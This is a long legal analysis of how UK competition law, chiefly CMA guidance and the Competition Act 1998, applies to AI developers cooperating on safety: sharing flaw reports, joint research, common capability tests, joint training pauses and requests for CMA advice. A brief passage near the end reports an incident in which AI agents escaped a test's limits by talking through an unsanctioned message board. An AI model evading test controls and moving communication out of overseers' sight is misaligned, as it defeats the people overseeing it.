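Whether information is competitively sensitive depends mainly on how useful it would be to a rival planning its own strategy. Suppose A finds that a series of prompts makes its model explain how to break into a hospital's computers. If A describes the prompts and its fix to the other three, they can protect their own models but learn little about what A plans to sell or charge. It would be much riskier for A to add that the flaw had delayed its next model from March to June, or that it was short of computing capacity.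 The CMA lists future capacity, commercial strategy, sales forecasts and a potential entrant's launch plans among the subjects of past exchanges that were restrictions by object.

Unreleased models are the main difficulty, because a warning about a dangerous ability is most useful before release but can also reveal a developer's plans to its rivals. The closest example in the guidance involves competitors who meet to prepare a joint position on new regulation. They may exchange historic information about the regulated features of their existing products, as long as it does not reveal their plans. If they discuss future products, or say how they would react to each other, they risk restricting competition by object. By analogy, the four developers could safely discuss how last year's models failed a test, but A should be careful about sharing the scores of a model it plans to launch in the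 spring.

Companies can break the law in a single conversation. In a case against Balmoral Tanks, the infringement was one exchange of information at one meeting in July 2012. The CMA presumes that a company uses what it hears from a competitor, unless the company publicly distances itself or reports the matter. If an engineer from A mentions a launch date on a safety call, the others should object at once, have the objection minuted and leave if the discussion continues.

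When developers want statistics, it helps to combine figures from several companies. Each developer could tell a neutral body how many serious incidents it had last year, and the body could publish the total. This works poorly with very few participants. If only A and B took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The CMA also warns that in a very tight and stable market, even combined data can help companies maintain collusion. The AI market is concentrated, which increases this risk, but frequent disruptive innovation makes collusion harder to sustain.

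However, a total does not help anyone fix a flaw, so the developers could use what the CMA calls a trustee, an independent third party that collects sensitive information and passes on only what the others need. Developer A would send the trustee a full report, and the trustee would remove the customer's name, the unreleased model and the planned release date before sending the prompts and the fix to B, C and D. Each developer could also limit access to a clean team of security engineers.

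The four developers should open the arrangement to other companies. Together they have 80% of the market, and a smaller company without access to their warnings could find it harder to sell a secure product. The CMA suggests fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory conditions for access to shared databases. Because a leak would help attackers, a requirement to store reports securely would presumably be acceptable if it applied equally to A.

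Developers could publish the details of a flaw once they have all fixed it, because information readily available to everyone is rarely sensitive. CMS's *Collaborating with competitors*, a law firm briefing, notes that the CMA is stricter than the European Commission about public information. The CMA may treat an exchange of publicly available data as a restriction by object if, for example, competitors reassure each other about future prices. This stricter approach should not affect a published description of a flaw.

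With these safeguards, the developers do not need advice from the CMA to share information about flaws in existing models. They would have more reason to ask about regularly exchanging test results for unreleased models. Encouragement from a government body would not exempt that exchange from the Chapter I prohibition, though a legal requirement would.

### Joint research

According to the CMA, basic research, which is work done mainly to gain new knowledge of underlying principles, generally does not restrict competition. A safety study of how neural networks store facts might qualify. The CMA takes the same view of projects that none of the parties could carry out alone, unless they could have cooperated in a less restrictive way.

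The developers can also agree a general research programme before choosing projects. In one of the CMA's examples, three leading renewable energy companies sign a memorandum with common aims and rules for later projects. The memorandum does not restrict competition because it does not commit the companies to any particular project, but they have to assess each project under competition law when they agree on it.

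For more commercial work, developers can consider the research and development block exemption, whose conditions are in the UK Government's *The Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022* (2022). The definition of research and development includes technical testing, so an agreement to test models jointly may qualify. The exemption has two size tests, and which one applies depends on what the research is meant to produce.

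If the parties compete to sell a product that the research could improve or replace, their combined share must be no more than 25% of any relevant market when they sign. A different test applies if at least two of the parties would otherwise pursue the research separately, and the research either would create an entirely new market or has an aim too broad to define as a particular product. There must then be at least three comparable research efforts outside the project, three outsiders able to start their own, or a mix of the two that adds up to three.

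Suppose some of the four developers want to work together to make their existing models harder to misuse. Only C and D could do so within the limit, with a combined 20%. B already has 25%, so adding any of the others would put it over the limit, and A is over the limit on its own.

Suppose the four developers want to build an entirely new kind of safety tool, and each has the staff, money and technology to do it alone. Market share no longer matters, but each developer that joins the project leaves one fewer outside rival. If A and B work together, C and D count as two rivals, and A and B need to find one more.

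| Developers in the project | Combined share | Research to improve existing models | Extra rivals needed for a new kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 20% | Within the 25% limit | One |
| B and D | 30% | Needs individual analysis | One |
| A and D, or B and C | 40% | Needs individual analysis | One |
| A and C | 50% | Needs individual analysis | One |
| A and B | 60% | Needs individual analysis | One |
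| B, C and D | 45% | Needs individual analysis | Two |
| A, C and D | 55% | Needs individual analysis | Two |
| A, B and D | 65% | Needs individual analysis | Two |
| A, B and C | 75% | Needs individual analysis | Two |
| All four | 80% | Needs individual analysis | Three |

The extra rivals could be smaller developers, universities or start-ups. The parties need reliable evidence that these rivals have suitable staff, money and expertise, and could bring the results to the UK. A press release might help show this, but a vague ambition to work on AI safety would not.

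It is often unclear which test applies to safety research. A tool for detecting deception could be a new product, but if A and B built it into their models, it would improve something they already sell. A project that falls under both tests must pass both, so A and B cannot avoid the 25% limit by calling an improvement a new tool.

The relevant market is also uncertain. C might have 15% of the market for general-purpose models but 30% of the market for AI coding assistants. If D also sold coding assistants and the research would improve them, C and D would fail the test. Companies normally calculate their shares from the previous calendar year's sales, or from a three-year average if that year was unusual. Because AI markets change quickly, either figure may be out of date. But growth in the parties' market share after signing does not end the exemption, which lasts as long as the research.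 If the parties also exploit the results jointly, the exemption continues for seven years after the first resulting product goes on sale in the UK.

A large developer can still work with a university that neither sells AI models nor is likely to. A's 35% share would not matter, because the limit applies only to competitors. But if the university was already pursuing the same new tool, the two would be competing in research, and there would need to be three rivals outside their partnership.

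C and D's agreement must also give both of them access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use. If they plan to use the results separately, each must also have access to any of the other's existing know-how that is indispensable for doing so. C can charge D for access, but not so much that D is effectively shut out.

Some clauses, known as hardcore restrictions, cancel the exemption for the whole agreement. C and D generally cannot limit output or sales or fix prices, and they cannot stop each other from doing research in the same field after the project ends. They would therefore probably lose the exemption if they promised not to release any new model until their joint tool was ready. Developers might see such a promise as a natural part of a safety project.

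Other clauses, called excluded restrictions, lose their own protection, but the rest of the agreement stays protected if it can stand without them. One is a promise not to challenge the other party's relevant patents after the research ends. Another is a promise not to license the results to anyone else, although that promise is allowed if at least one party uses the results commercially in the UK.

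C might later want to license the tool to a smaller competitor to build into that competitor's own model. The UK Government's *The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026* (2026) has provided a separate block exemption for such licences since 1 May 2026. It allows two competitors a combined share of up to 20% of the market for the products, so C could license a company with up to 5%, subject to other conditions. The order also made minor changes to the research exemption but did not change its thresholds.

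### Research outside the block exemption

A project that fails the tests may still be lawful, but the parties have to analyse it on its own facts. In one of the CMA's examples, two makers of vehicle components with 15% and 20% of the market combine their research to improve an existing part. Their combined share of 35% is over the 25% limit, but the CMA still thinks the project is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably, because three other significant manufacturers compete with them, products are replaced every three to five years, and the two companies will keep making and selling the part separately. If the project did restrict competition, it would probably qualify for the section 9 exemption.

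B and D could make a similar case with their 30%, especially if they kept selling their models independently. A and B would find it harder with 60%, since C and D might not put enough pressure on them.

The CMA takes a much less favourable view when the only two competitors in a field merge projects that are almost finished. In another example, two companies have each developed a prototype of a new electronic component and expect to launch in about 18 months. They agree to develop one and abandon the other, which would allow a launch in less than a year. The CMA thinks the agreement is likely to be illegal, because the time saved is unlikely to make up for the loss of competition and choice. A and B could be in the same position if they had the only two nearly finished tools for detecting deception. They could reduce the risk by sharing test data while continuing to develop both tools.

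Very small companies have another option, because an agreement between competitors with a combined market share of no more than 10% generally does not restrict competition appreciably, unless it restricts competition by object. D could rely on this when working with a developer whose share is 5% or less, but not with C.

C, D and developers doing basic research therefore need careful drafting more than they need the CMA's advice. The case for asking the CMA would be strongest if A and B planned a joint project that was close to the market and had few outside rivals.

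### Common tests and thresholds

A common test is easier to defend than a common threshold. If the four developers agree on a way to measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, customers and governments can compare the results, and each developer still decides what to sell. If they also agree not to release any model scoring above 60 without extra safeguards, they have limited each developer's freedom to make that decision.

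The CMA's guidelines include two relevant worked examples, one about a standard that competitors cannot satisfy and one about a transparent, non-binding standard that covers much of a market. According to CMS, the guidelines largely mirror the European Commission's. The Commission's guidelines treat a standard as normally harmless if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A published, voluntary test for biological risks could meet all these conditions, in which case the developers would not need to ask the CMA about it.

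The test must not exclude smaller companies. If it cost £3 million per model, A could easily pay, but a start-up might be unable to launch. The developers could offer a cheaper version for small models or accept other equally reliable tests. They should also let an independent tester examine unreleased models, so that they do not see each other's scores before launch.

A minimum standard carries less legal risk than a maximum. In the CMA's example about regulation, the competitors would restrict competition by object if they agreed not to sell products that exceed the legal requirements. A and B likewise could not agree to offer only the safeguards in the common standard, because this would stop them from competing to be safer.

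The effect of a threshold depends on whether developers can meet it. If suitable safeguards exist, A can add them and release its model, and the threshold works like a quality standard. If they do not exist, nobody can release a model that scores above 60 until someone invents them. The developers would then have agreed to delay, even if the document contains no date.

A voluntary threshold that each developer applies to its own models is less risky, because any developer can depart from it. It might still bind them in practice if they monitored each other or punished those that departed from it. The developers probably have the strongest reason to ask the CMA for advice about a binding threshold covering 80% of the market, because it has a plausible safety benefit and the CMA could suggest changes to make it less restrictive.

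### Agreements to delay or limit training

Suppose the four developers agree not to train any model above a certain size for six months. This would limit technical development, which the Chapter I prohibition expressly mentions, and it resembles the output limits that the CMA treats as restrictions by object. The CMA says that even a research agreement may restrict competition by object if its real purpose is to prevent or delay new products.

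The developers would say that they wanted to protect the public, not to raise prices. As in the Irish beef case, a good aim would not be enough by itself. The CMA would also consider any significant benefits to competition. Fewer catastrophic accidents would benefit the public but would not obviously benefit competition.

The answer could depend on how long the restriction lasts and how much it covers. A two-week hold on one feature while all four fix the same flaw is very different from an open-ended limit on training. A short hold might be lawful as an ancillary restriction if the joint repair would be impossible without it, but not if it merely made the repair easier. An agreement to keep a flaw secret until everyone has fixed it is easier to justify, because it need not delay any product.

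A by-object finding would affect even small developers. D could not rely on the 10% rule, and C and D would normally lose their block exemption if they promised to limit output. The developers would have to rely on the section 9 exemption and prove on the balance of probabilities that the pause met all four conditions.

The developers would need to show what the pause would achieve. A delay that only moves the same danger from March to September has little value. They might argue that they would use the time to finish a safeguard, but they would need convincing evidence that it would work and that they would not otherwise have finished it in time.

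The developers would also have to explain why no less restrictive option would work. The CMA could ask why each developer could not add safeguards or pause alone, why joint research would not be enough, and why they needed six months instead of three. Their best answer would probably be that any developer pausing alone would lose customers to the others without making the public safer.

The condition on competition creates a dilemma, because the more effective the pause was, the more competition it would probably eliminate. The four developers, which hold 80% of the market, would still compete on price and service but would stop competing to build larger models. They could point to competition from the companies with the other 20%, but if those companies were able to build equally powerful models, the pause would do much less to reduce the danger.

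A developer can avoid most of these problems by deciding alone. Competition law does not stop companies from responding intelligently to what others do, so A can pause its own training and B can independently choose to follow. However, the CMA advises companies not to publicly announce strategic steps that depend on their competitors. If A said it would pause as soon as B and C agreed to, it could be inviting them to coordinate. A would be safer announcing its own decision and asking the government to regulate the whole industry.

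Developers need legal advice before they discuss a joint pause, partly because some cartel conduct is also a criminal offence. Asking the CMA could help them find a narrower alternative but is unlikely to make a broad pause acceptable.

### Whether public safety is a consumer benefit

To qualify for the section 9 exemption, the developers must give consumers a fair share of the benefits. Some safety work easily meets this condition, such as a safeguard that stops a chatbot from leaking its users' medical records, because those users get a better product. It is much harder to assess a safeguard that protects people who have never used the chatbot, for example by making it less likely that someone will use AI to start an epidemic.

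Suppose developers agree to a six-month pause that would cost their customers £200 million in lost benefits. The pause would also reduce the chance of an accident causing £50 billion of harm in the UK from 2% to 1%. The expected benefit is 1% of £50 billion, or £500 million. If 30% of the public are customers and everyone is equally at risk, the customers' share is £150 million. This is less than their £200 million loss, so the agreement would fail under the ordinary rule. Under an approach like the one for climate change agreements, the whole £500 million would count and the agreement would pass.

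The CMA's definition of consumers could narrow the gap because it includes indirect users as well as direct ones. A bank's customers might therefore count if the bank used A's model to serve them. If this raised the proportion from 30% to 60%, the consumers' share would be £300 million, and the agreement would pass even under the ordinary rule. As more businesses use AI, more people will be at least indirect users.

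The result also depends on the estimate of how much the pause would reduce the chance of an accident, which may be little better than a guess. If the reduction were only 0.3 percentage points, the total benefit would be £150 million and the agreement would fail under either rule. The developers would need cogent evidence for their figure, and such evidence is difficult to produce for an accident that has never happened.

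One argument for extending the CMA's climate approach to AI safety is that companies face a similar problem in both areas. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose business to its rivals, as may a company that pays more for cleaner energy. In both cases everyone shares the benefit, including the customers who face the delays or higher prices. A catastrophic AI accident could also do irreversible damage, like the climate tipping points that the CMA cited as a reason for its rule.

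There are strong arguments against an extension. AI risk has no equivalent of the emissions targets and official carbon values that parties to a climate change agreement can use. According to CMS, the draft rule was also based on the view that industry cooperation would be essential to reaching net zero. It is less clear that developers must cooperate to make AI safe, since governments could regulate them instead.

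The CMA has already refused to extend the rule to biodiversity loss. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA publishes its sustainability guidance*, the CMA's guidance on green agreements otherwise generally follows the European Commission's approach. Extending the rule to AI would therefore widen the gap between the UK and EU approaches and make things harder for developers that operate in both places. A broad rule could also let companies restrict competition whenever they claimed to serve the public, which is a particular concern when the companies asking for a slowdown include the market leader.

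The arguments against extending the climate approach to AI safety are stronger for a general pause, which would clearly harm competition for uncertain benefits. They are weaker for a narrow measure with a measurable result, such as a joint safeguard that blocks a known method of attack. The approach currently covers only climate change, so developers should base their case on benefits to their direct and indirect users, and treat the protection of everyone else as supporting evidence.

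The CMA can also take public safety into account without changing the rule. It can choose not to prioritise an investigation into a useful safety project, as it did for combination therapies, although this would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

### The dispute over an exemption

In the United States, Amodei's request for a waiver has led to a debate about whether existing law is enough. On 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most of the experts, who were discussing US law, opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities.

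Some contributors thought the law could already distinguish genuine safety work from a cartel. One contributor suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under the current rules. Another argued that major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and that the government should regulate them in advance instead of exempting them.

The most common view was that guidance would be useful but an exemption would not. Several contributors recommended business review letters, in which the US Department of Justice says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. One also mentioned advisory opinions from the Federal Trade Commission, the other main US competition authority. These letters and opinions are the closest US equivalents to the CMA's informal advice. The same contributor warned that industries had a long history of setting anti-competitive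 standards in the name of safety.

At least one contributor thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, and feared a "slippery slope" without either.

The sharpest disagreement was about whether safety can justify a loss of competition. One contributor objected to asking the authorities to weigh the two, because this was outside their expertise and could lead them to consider many other social goals. The contributor also thought the US Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* might rule out such weighing. The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument.

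In Britain, section 9 expressly allows technical or economic progress to outweigh a restriction if its other conditions are met. British developers therefore have a legal route that the contributor thought might not exist in the United States, although it is difficult to use for a joint pause, for the reasons above.

European officials have said less about joint safety work. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top competition enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. If competition does reduce AI risks, as the headline suggests, a joint slowdown could increase some of the dangers it was meant to prevent. A senior US official said in the same report that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. CMS points out that complying with the CMA's guidance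 does not protect developers under EU law, so those that work across borders need to follow both the UK and EU debates.

In Britain, developers seem not to need an exemption to share information about flaws, do research together or set voluntary tests. The existing rules already allow much of this work, and guidance could settle many of the remaining doubts. But guidance cannot make a broad agreement to delay lawful if the agreement fails the section 9 conditions. Developers that want such an agreement would need the government to make an exclusion order or require the delay by law. If Parliament required every developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model, A to D could comply without an exemption, but they would still have to compete on everything the law left them free to decide.

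## Putting an AI safety project to the CMA

The CMA does not appear to have directly addressed safety cooperation between AI developers. Up to early December 2026, its statements on AI dealt mainly with the small number of companies that control the leading models, the risk that algorithms will help businesses collude, and the treatment of consumers. Developers with a joint safety project would be raising a new subject with an authority that already watches them closely.

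### What the CMA has said about AI

The CMA began with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. It published a report in autumn 2023, an update on 11 April 2024 and a technical report five days later. According to *CMA reports signal tighter scrutiny of AI model markets* (Hobson, Koponen and Caro, 2024), the CMA was increasingly concerned that competition in AI was not working as it should. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* reports that it had found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments. Cooley's *UK Antitrust Enforcer Outlines Growing Concerns for AI Foundation Model Markets* (2024) predicted that the CMA would examine partnership agreements under ordinary competition law where it could not use its merger powers.

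In July 2024 the CMA agreed shared principles on AI with its American and European counterparts. According to UKTN (2024), the principles are to discourage tactics that exclude rivals, encourage AI technologies to work together, and give businesses and consumers a wide choice. A safety test that only the largest companies could afford would conflict with these principles, although none of them concerns safety.

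On 2 March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into whether the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by CoStar. Two days later, the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) discussed the growing influence of algorithms on prices and choice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* reports a further concern that AI agents might collude or exchange information even if the people behind them have made no agreement.

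The CMA's most recent statement on AI, dated 24 November 2026, concerns Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the UK that day. Meta had told the CMA about its plans several weeks earlier and changed its terms and conditions after their discussions. The CMA (2026) added that it was happy to engage with other businesses planning such products. However, its talks with Meta were about consumer law, on which it had already published guidance for AI agents.

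### Whether the CMA would take up a request

AI is in one of the eight sectors where the CMA most wants to support cooperation. In its discussion paper *Scale ups and competition policy*, the CMA asked businesses in those sectors for evidence, including on cooperation that could help companies expand. A safety project fits this agenda only if the developers can connect safety with growth.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth. The developers could use this as background but could not claim those gains for their own project, since nobody knows how much a shared safety test would contribute.

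The CMA would also have good reasons to decline. Its staff are limited, and it might think American authorities better placed to act, because most of the leading developers are American. Another reason is the government's strategic steer of May 2025, which, according to ICLE, a US think tank, directs the CMA to focus on harms with a "clear and direct UK impact" and to consider the role of other jurisdictions. The developers should therefore explain the project's connection to the UK, such as a London research team or a risk to UK hospitals.

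The demand for concrete evidence also poses a problem, because Amodei and Altman disagree about whether safety work needs a waiver. The CMA could reasonably ask why it should resolve a doubt that OpenAI, one of the largest developers, does not seem to share.

AI also has no equivalent of the Green Agreements Guidance, so the CMA would have to start from the general rules on horizontal agreements. Pharmaceutical companies had no guidance of their own either when they asked about combination therapies, but they obtained a prioritisation statement by bringing the CMA a detailed procedure.

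The CMA would probably reply to a well-prepared request about sharing test results, and might offer a meeting. A published answer seems less likely than not, but would be more likely if the government supported the request or smaller developers had the same question.

### Who should apply

A single developer can apply soonest because it does not have to agree anything with its rivals first. However, its evidence will be weaker, because Developer A can describe its own doubts but can only guess why B has not cooperated. The CMA may also suspect that the market leader has designed the project to suit itself.

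A joint application solves the problem of evidence, but the four developers have to discuss their plans to write it. They can limit the risk by having outside lawyers collect each company's answers separately. Each company can then send its confidential figures directly to the CMA.

A neutral body can do the same job, and once the project starts it can act as the trustee through which the developers exchange information. But it has to be careful, because intermediaries can be investigated too. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* points out that CoStar is under investigation in the hotels case, along with the chains that used its tool.

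The best applicant for A to D is probably a neutral body with a signed letter from each developer confirming the facts about that developer. A letter from a smaller company that wants to join would help to show that the project is not only for the market leaders.

### What to ask for

The developers have four realistic options, none of which they can demand as a right.

| Option | What it could give them | Main drawback | Nearest precedent |
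|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | Early warning of problems | Nothing they can show to others | Meta's talks about Muse, under consumer law |
| Published view on their plan | An answer that fits their facts | No procedure exists outside the environmental field | The four environmental responses |
| Prioritisation statement | Conditions that any developer can follow | Leaves the legal question open | Combination therapies |
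| Sector guidance | Help for the whole industry | Often too general for a difficult case | Universities |

A to D should start by talking to the CMA, and bring a procedure detailed enough to support a prioritisation statement. The statement would also cover a fifth developer that followed the same procedure, so the CMA would get more benefit from its effort. If the CMA thinks the plan is plainly harmless, short published guidance would be better, because a promise not to prioritise an investigation can suggest there is something to investigate.

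The applicants should make their request through the August 2025 invitation. The *Collaborating with other businesses* page now refers readers to a section on contacting the CMA about beneficial cooperation, and the applicants should check that section for requirements before drafting. They cannot use the environmental procedure, but its submission guide is a useful checklist.

### What to disclose

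The applicants should disclose the facts that count against them. If a manager at A has written a memo saying that the common test will slow D down, they should include it, because an answer the CMA gave without considering it would be of little use. They should also say who pays for the neutral body, what the developers have already discussed, and whether anyone has approached an authority abroad.

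The CMA needs to know what kinds of information the developers would exchange, who would see it and when. It does not need the information itself, such as test scores, release dates or the prompts that make a model explain how to grow a virus, so the request should leave that out.

The invitation does not explain how the CMA will treat what a business sends, so the applicants should ask before they send anything sensitive. *Transparency and disclosure* sets out the CMA's general approach. It would be sensible to prepare a version of the request without the confidential details, and to give a reason for each deletion.

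### The request from A, B, C and D

Suppose the four developers want to share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. A new charity would collect the results. Each developer would also run the same test before releasing a model. The charity's statement of facts could follow this outline:

1. **Parties.** A, B, C and D together have 80% of the UK market for general-purpose AI models. They pay for the charity in proportion to their sales but appoint only two of its seven trustees.
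2. **Problem.** The developers use different tests, so a score of 40 from A and 70 from B may describe equally dangerous models. When one developer discovers a new danger, the others may not hear of it for months.
3. **Common test.** Each developer runs the test before release. There is no pass mark, and each decides alone whether and when to release. The charity must offer a testing date within five working days, and a developer can go ahead without the test if it does not.
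4. **Exchange.** Each developer sends its result to the charity. If other models may pose the same danger, the charity immediately tells the other developers what the danger is and how to test for it, without naming the developer or the model. It circulates exact scores 30 days after the model's release.
5. **Limits.** The developers do not discuss prices, customers, computing capacity or launch dates. Any of them can leave without a penalty.
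6. **Access.** Any developer can join on the same terms, with a lower fee for small companies.
7. **What would happen otherwise.** A and B would continue with their own tests and publish some of the results. C and D would publish nothing.
8. **Status.** The exchange has not begun. The developers have met twice with lawyers present, and the minutes are attached.

Most of the safeguards are part of the plan itself. The charity would also log everything it sends out, bar staff from working for a developer for a year after they leave, and have an outside lawyer review the log every six months.

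The evidence of deterrence should show that competition law is stopping the project. C could describe a day in March when its engineers wanted to send B the results for an unreleased model and its lawyers refused, because they could not say whether the results were competitively sensitive. B could add that it then spent four months finding the same weakness. Each developer could confirm separately that it would join if the CMA removed the doubt, which would partly answer the suspicion that it really wants to keep its results secret.

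A real incident, such as the Hugging Face breach, would make the danger more concrete. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons science committee, recounted in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the OpenAI agents responsible had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. The applicants should mention the breach only if they can explain how their exchange would have helped, for instance by warning other developers to check whether their own agents could do the same. They should also mention Altman's view that no exemption is needed, since the CMA will probably already know of it.

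### Two questions the CMA could answer

The first question is about the exchange: "Would the warnings described in paragraph 4 reveal competitively sensitive information about an unreleased model and, if so, what change would remove the concern?" The CMA can answer this from the facts in the request and, if it has a concern, suggest a remedy.

Suppose the developers first drafted the other question as "Can AI companies work together to stop dangerous models being released?" The CMA could say only that it depends, because the question leaves out what the companies would do and who would decide that a model was dangerous. It also describes a joint refusal to release models, which is much riskier under competition law than the actual plan.

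A better version would be: "Would the common test restrict competition if all four developers had to run it before release, but each could still release a model whatever its score?" This identifies the one obligation the developers would accept and the freedom they would keep.

The charity then emails the CMA a two-page summary and asks for a call. Suppose the CMA points out that a warning can identify a developer without naming it. If everyone in the industry knows that A is about to launch a model, B, C and D can learn from a February warning what that model can do. The charity agrees to combine the developers' discoveries with its own researchers' in a monthly bulletin, and to send separate warnings only in an emergency. The CMA also asks why the developers need exact scores. They admit that they do not, and settle for low, medium and high bands.

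If the CMA then publishes a prioritisation statement, each developer checks with its own lawyers that the final agreement meets the conditions before signing. If the CMA declines to help, the developers still have a better plan than they started with. They can adopt it based on their own assessment, or limit it to sharing results for products already on sale.

### When to stop and wait

The August 2025 invitation does not say that a project must be on hold while the CMA considers it, but A to D should put theirs on hold anyway, as the CMA's formal procedures would require. In the meantime, they should not exchange results for unreleased models.

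Other work can continue. Each developer can run the common test on its own models, publish its results and report dangers to the government. The four can also share technical details of flaws in existing models, with the usual precautions.

If a developer discovers that its staff have already swapped scores or launch dates with a rival, it should stop the exchange, keep the records and take legal advice before anyone contacts the CMA.

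The developers also need a date after which they will stop waiting for the CMA. For example, they could decide at the outset that if they have had no substantive reply after six months, they will either go ahead on their own assessment or narrow the plan.

### An estimated timetable

No AI safety request is on record, so the following timetable is an estimate based on other cases.

| Stage | Estimate | Basis |
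|---|---|---|
| Preparing the facts and evidence | 2 to 3 months | No direct record, but WWF-UK took 11 weeks to answer one request for information |
| First email to first substantive reply | 1 to 2 months | 40 days for the letter on television |
| Full request to answer | 9 to 14 months | Nine and a half months from the builders' merchants' revised request, more than 13 from their first, and almost 12 for WWF-UK |
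| Answer to publication | Up to 1 month | 23 days at most in the environmental cases |
| **Total** | **12 to 20 months** | |

If the developers started work in January 2027, they could expect an answer between January and September 2028. They would probably have replaced their current models by then, so the request should describe a procedure that works for any model.

The process could be quicker. Meta's talks about Muse lasted several weeks, although they concerned existing consumer rules. The television reply was a letter to a minister, so a charity may have to wait longer.

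A to D could also ask for help in two stages, which is how universities received it. They could seek a short early statement about released models, then ask the harder question about unreleased ones.

### How a request can fail

The easiest mistake to avoid is describing the facts vaguely. If A to D say they will share "relevant safety information", the CMA cannot tell whether they mean a description of a flaw or a list of next year's models. The applicants may be vague because they have not yet agreed the details among themselves. If so, it is too early to ask the CMA for more than a conversation.

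A request can also fail because it mixes commercial terms with safety terms. For example, the agreement might bar developers from advertising that their test scores are better than their rivals'. This would stop them from competing on safety, even if they meant it to prevent misleading claims. The CMA would have to object to that clause and might doubt the purpose of the rest of the agreement. A timetable for model launches would harm the request even more.

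An agreement already in operation puts the CMA in a difficult position. If the four have been exchanging scores since the summer, they are telling an enforcement authority about something they have done rather than asking for help with a plan. They also lose their best evidence, because they can hardly claim that legal uncertainty deterred them.

Finally, the CMA may be unable to give a useful answer if companies withhold too much. AI developers have a better reason for secrecy than most businesses, because a detailed account of a test for biological weapons risks could itself be dangerous. But if they redact the whole description of the test, the CMA cannot judge what the results reveal or publish anything that would help other companies. They could explain the scoring and the flow of information to the CMA, and show the dangerous biological details only to government experts, who can confirm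 that the description is fair.

### What the AI Security Institute could contribute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the obvious source of such experts. This government body, founded in 2023, tests AI models and researches their risks. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, it is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

AISI could help most by confirming the technical facts, as NICE and NHS England did for the pharmaceutical companies. It could tell the CMA whether the danger is real, whether the common test measures it and whether the project would still work if the developers shared less information. The CMA's economists are unlikely to know whether an engineer needs an exact score to reproduce a weakness, but AISI's staff probably will.

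It could also bring the developers together. The CMA advises that officials who convene competitors should set a clear agenda, take thorough minutes and remind everyone before and during the meeting not to share sensitive information. If someone shares it anyway, the official should object straight away and end the meeting.

AISI might take the place of the charity, since it has the expertise and no products to sell. However, the CMA warns that competitors can exchange sensitive information unlawfully through a public authority as well as a private intermediary, so AISI would need the same limits on what it passed on. The CMA might also ask why the developers need an agreement if each could send its results to AISI and let AISI decide whom to warn.

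The CMA asks public bodies that approach it about competition law to involve the Competition Policy team in the business department, which is the CMA's sponsor within government. AISI should therefore copy that team into its letter of support.

### What ministers and Parliament could contribute

A minister could write to the CMA on the developers' behalf, as Murray did about television. If the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote and enclosed the charity's two questions, he would get a more specific answer than Murray did. Narayan is well placed to write because he holds posts in both the business department and the Cabinet Office.

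The Secretary of State could also make a public policy exclusion order, but only for what the CMA calls "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". A to D would find it hard to meet that test, since an exchange of test results with good safeguards may well be lawful already. A joint pause in an emergency would be more likely to meet it.

The other option is to require the common test by law. The CMA suggests that public authorities consider a legal requirement instead of encouraging businesses to agree among themselves. But the minister, Narayan, has shown little enthusiasm for a new law. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Narayan was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

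The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it suggested asking them what prevents competition from producing "a race to the bottom in safety". That question touches on the main argument for letting developers cooperate.

The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Its summary lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and none of them concerns competition law. The government had not published a response by early December.

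Several of the gaps still matter to A to D. The committee found that the UK has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, no independent verification of developers' safety claims and no power to halt the deployment of a model. If the government filled these gaps, public authorities would do some of the work that developers now want to do together, which would weaken the case for a private agreement. But a duty to report an incident to the government would not, by itself, allow a developer to report it to its rivals. If Parliament wanted warnings to reach other developers too, it would have to provide for that in law and specify what a warning could contain.

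## What the CMA's informal advice does and does not protect against

If the CMA tells the charity set up by A, B, C and D that it does not expect to take enforcement action against their exchange of test results, the developers face a much lower risk of action by the CMA. But the advice does not bind courts, foreign authorities or customers who think they have lost money, and it cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful.

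### Investigations and fines by the CMA

Under section 25 of the Competition Act 1998, the CMA can investigate whenever it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It keeps this power after giving favourable advice, but is unlikely to use it unless it learns something new. For example, it would probably investigate if it found an email in which A's staff call the exchange a good way to find out when B will launch.

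A competitor could complain to the CMA but would struggle to make it act. In 2009 the High Court rejected a challenge by Cityhook, a telecoms company, to the OFT's decision to drop an investigation into cable operators, accepting that the OFT had wide discretion over which cases to pursue. The competitor could still sue the developers directly.

The CMA can fine a company under section 36 only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. The open-door policy's promise of no fines does not cover the August 2025 invitation, so the developers should ask the CMA to include a similar promise in its reply.

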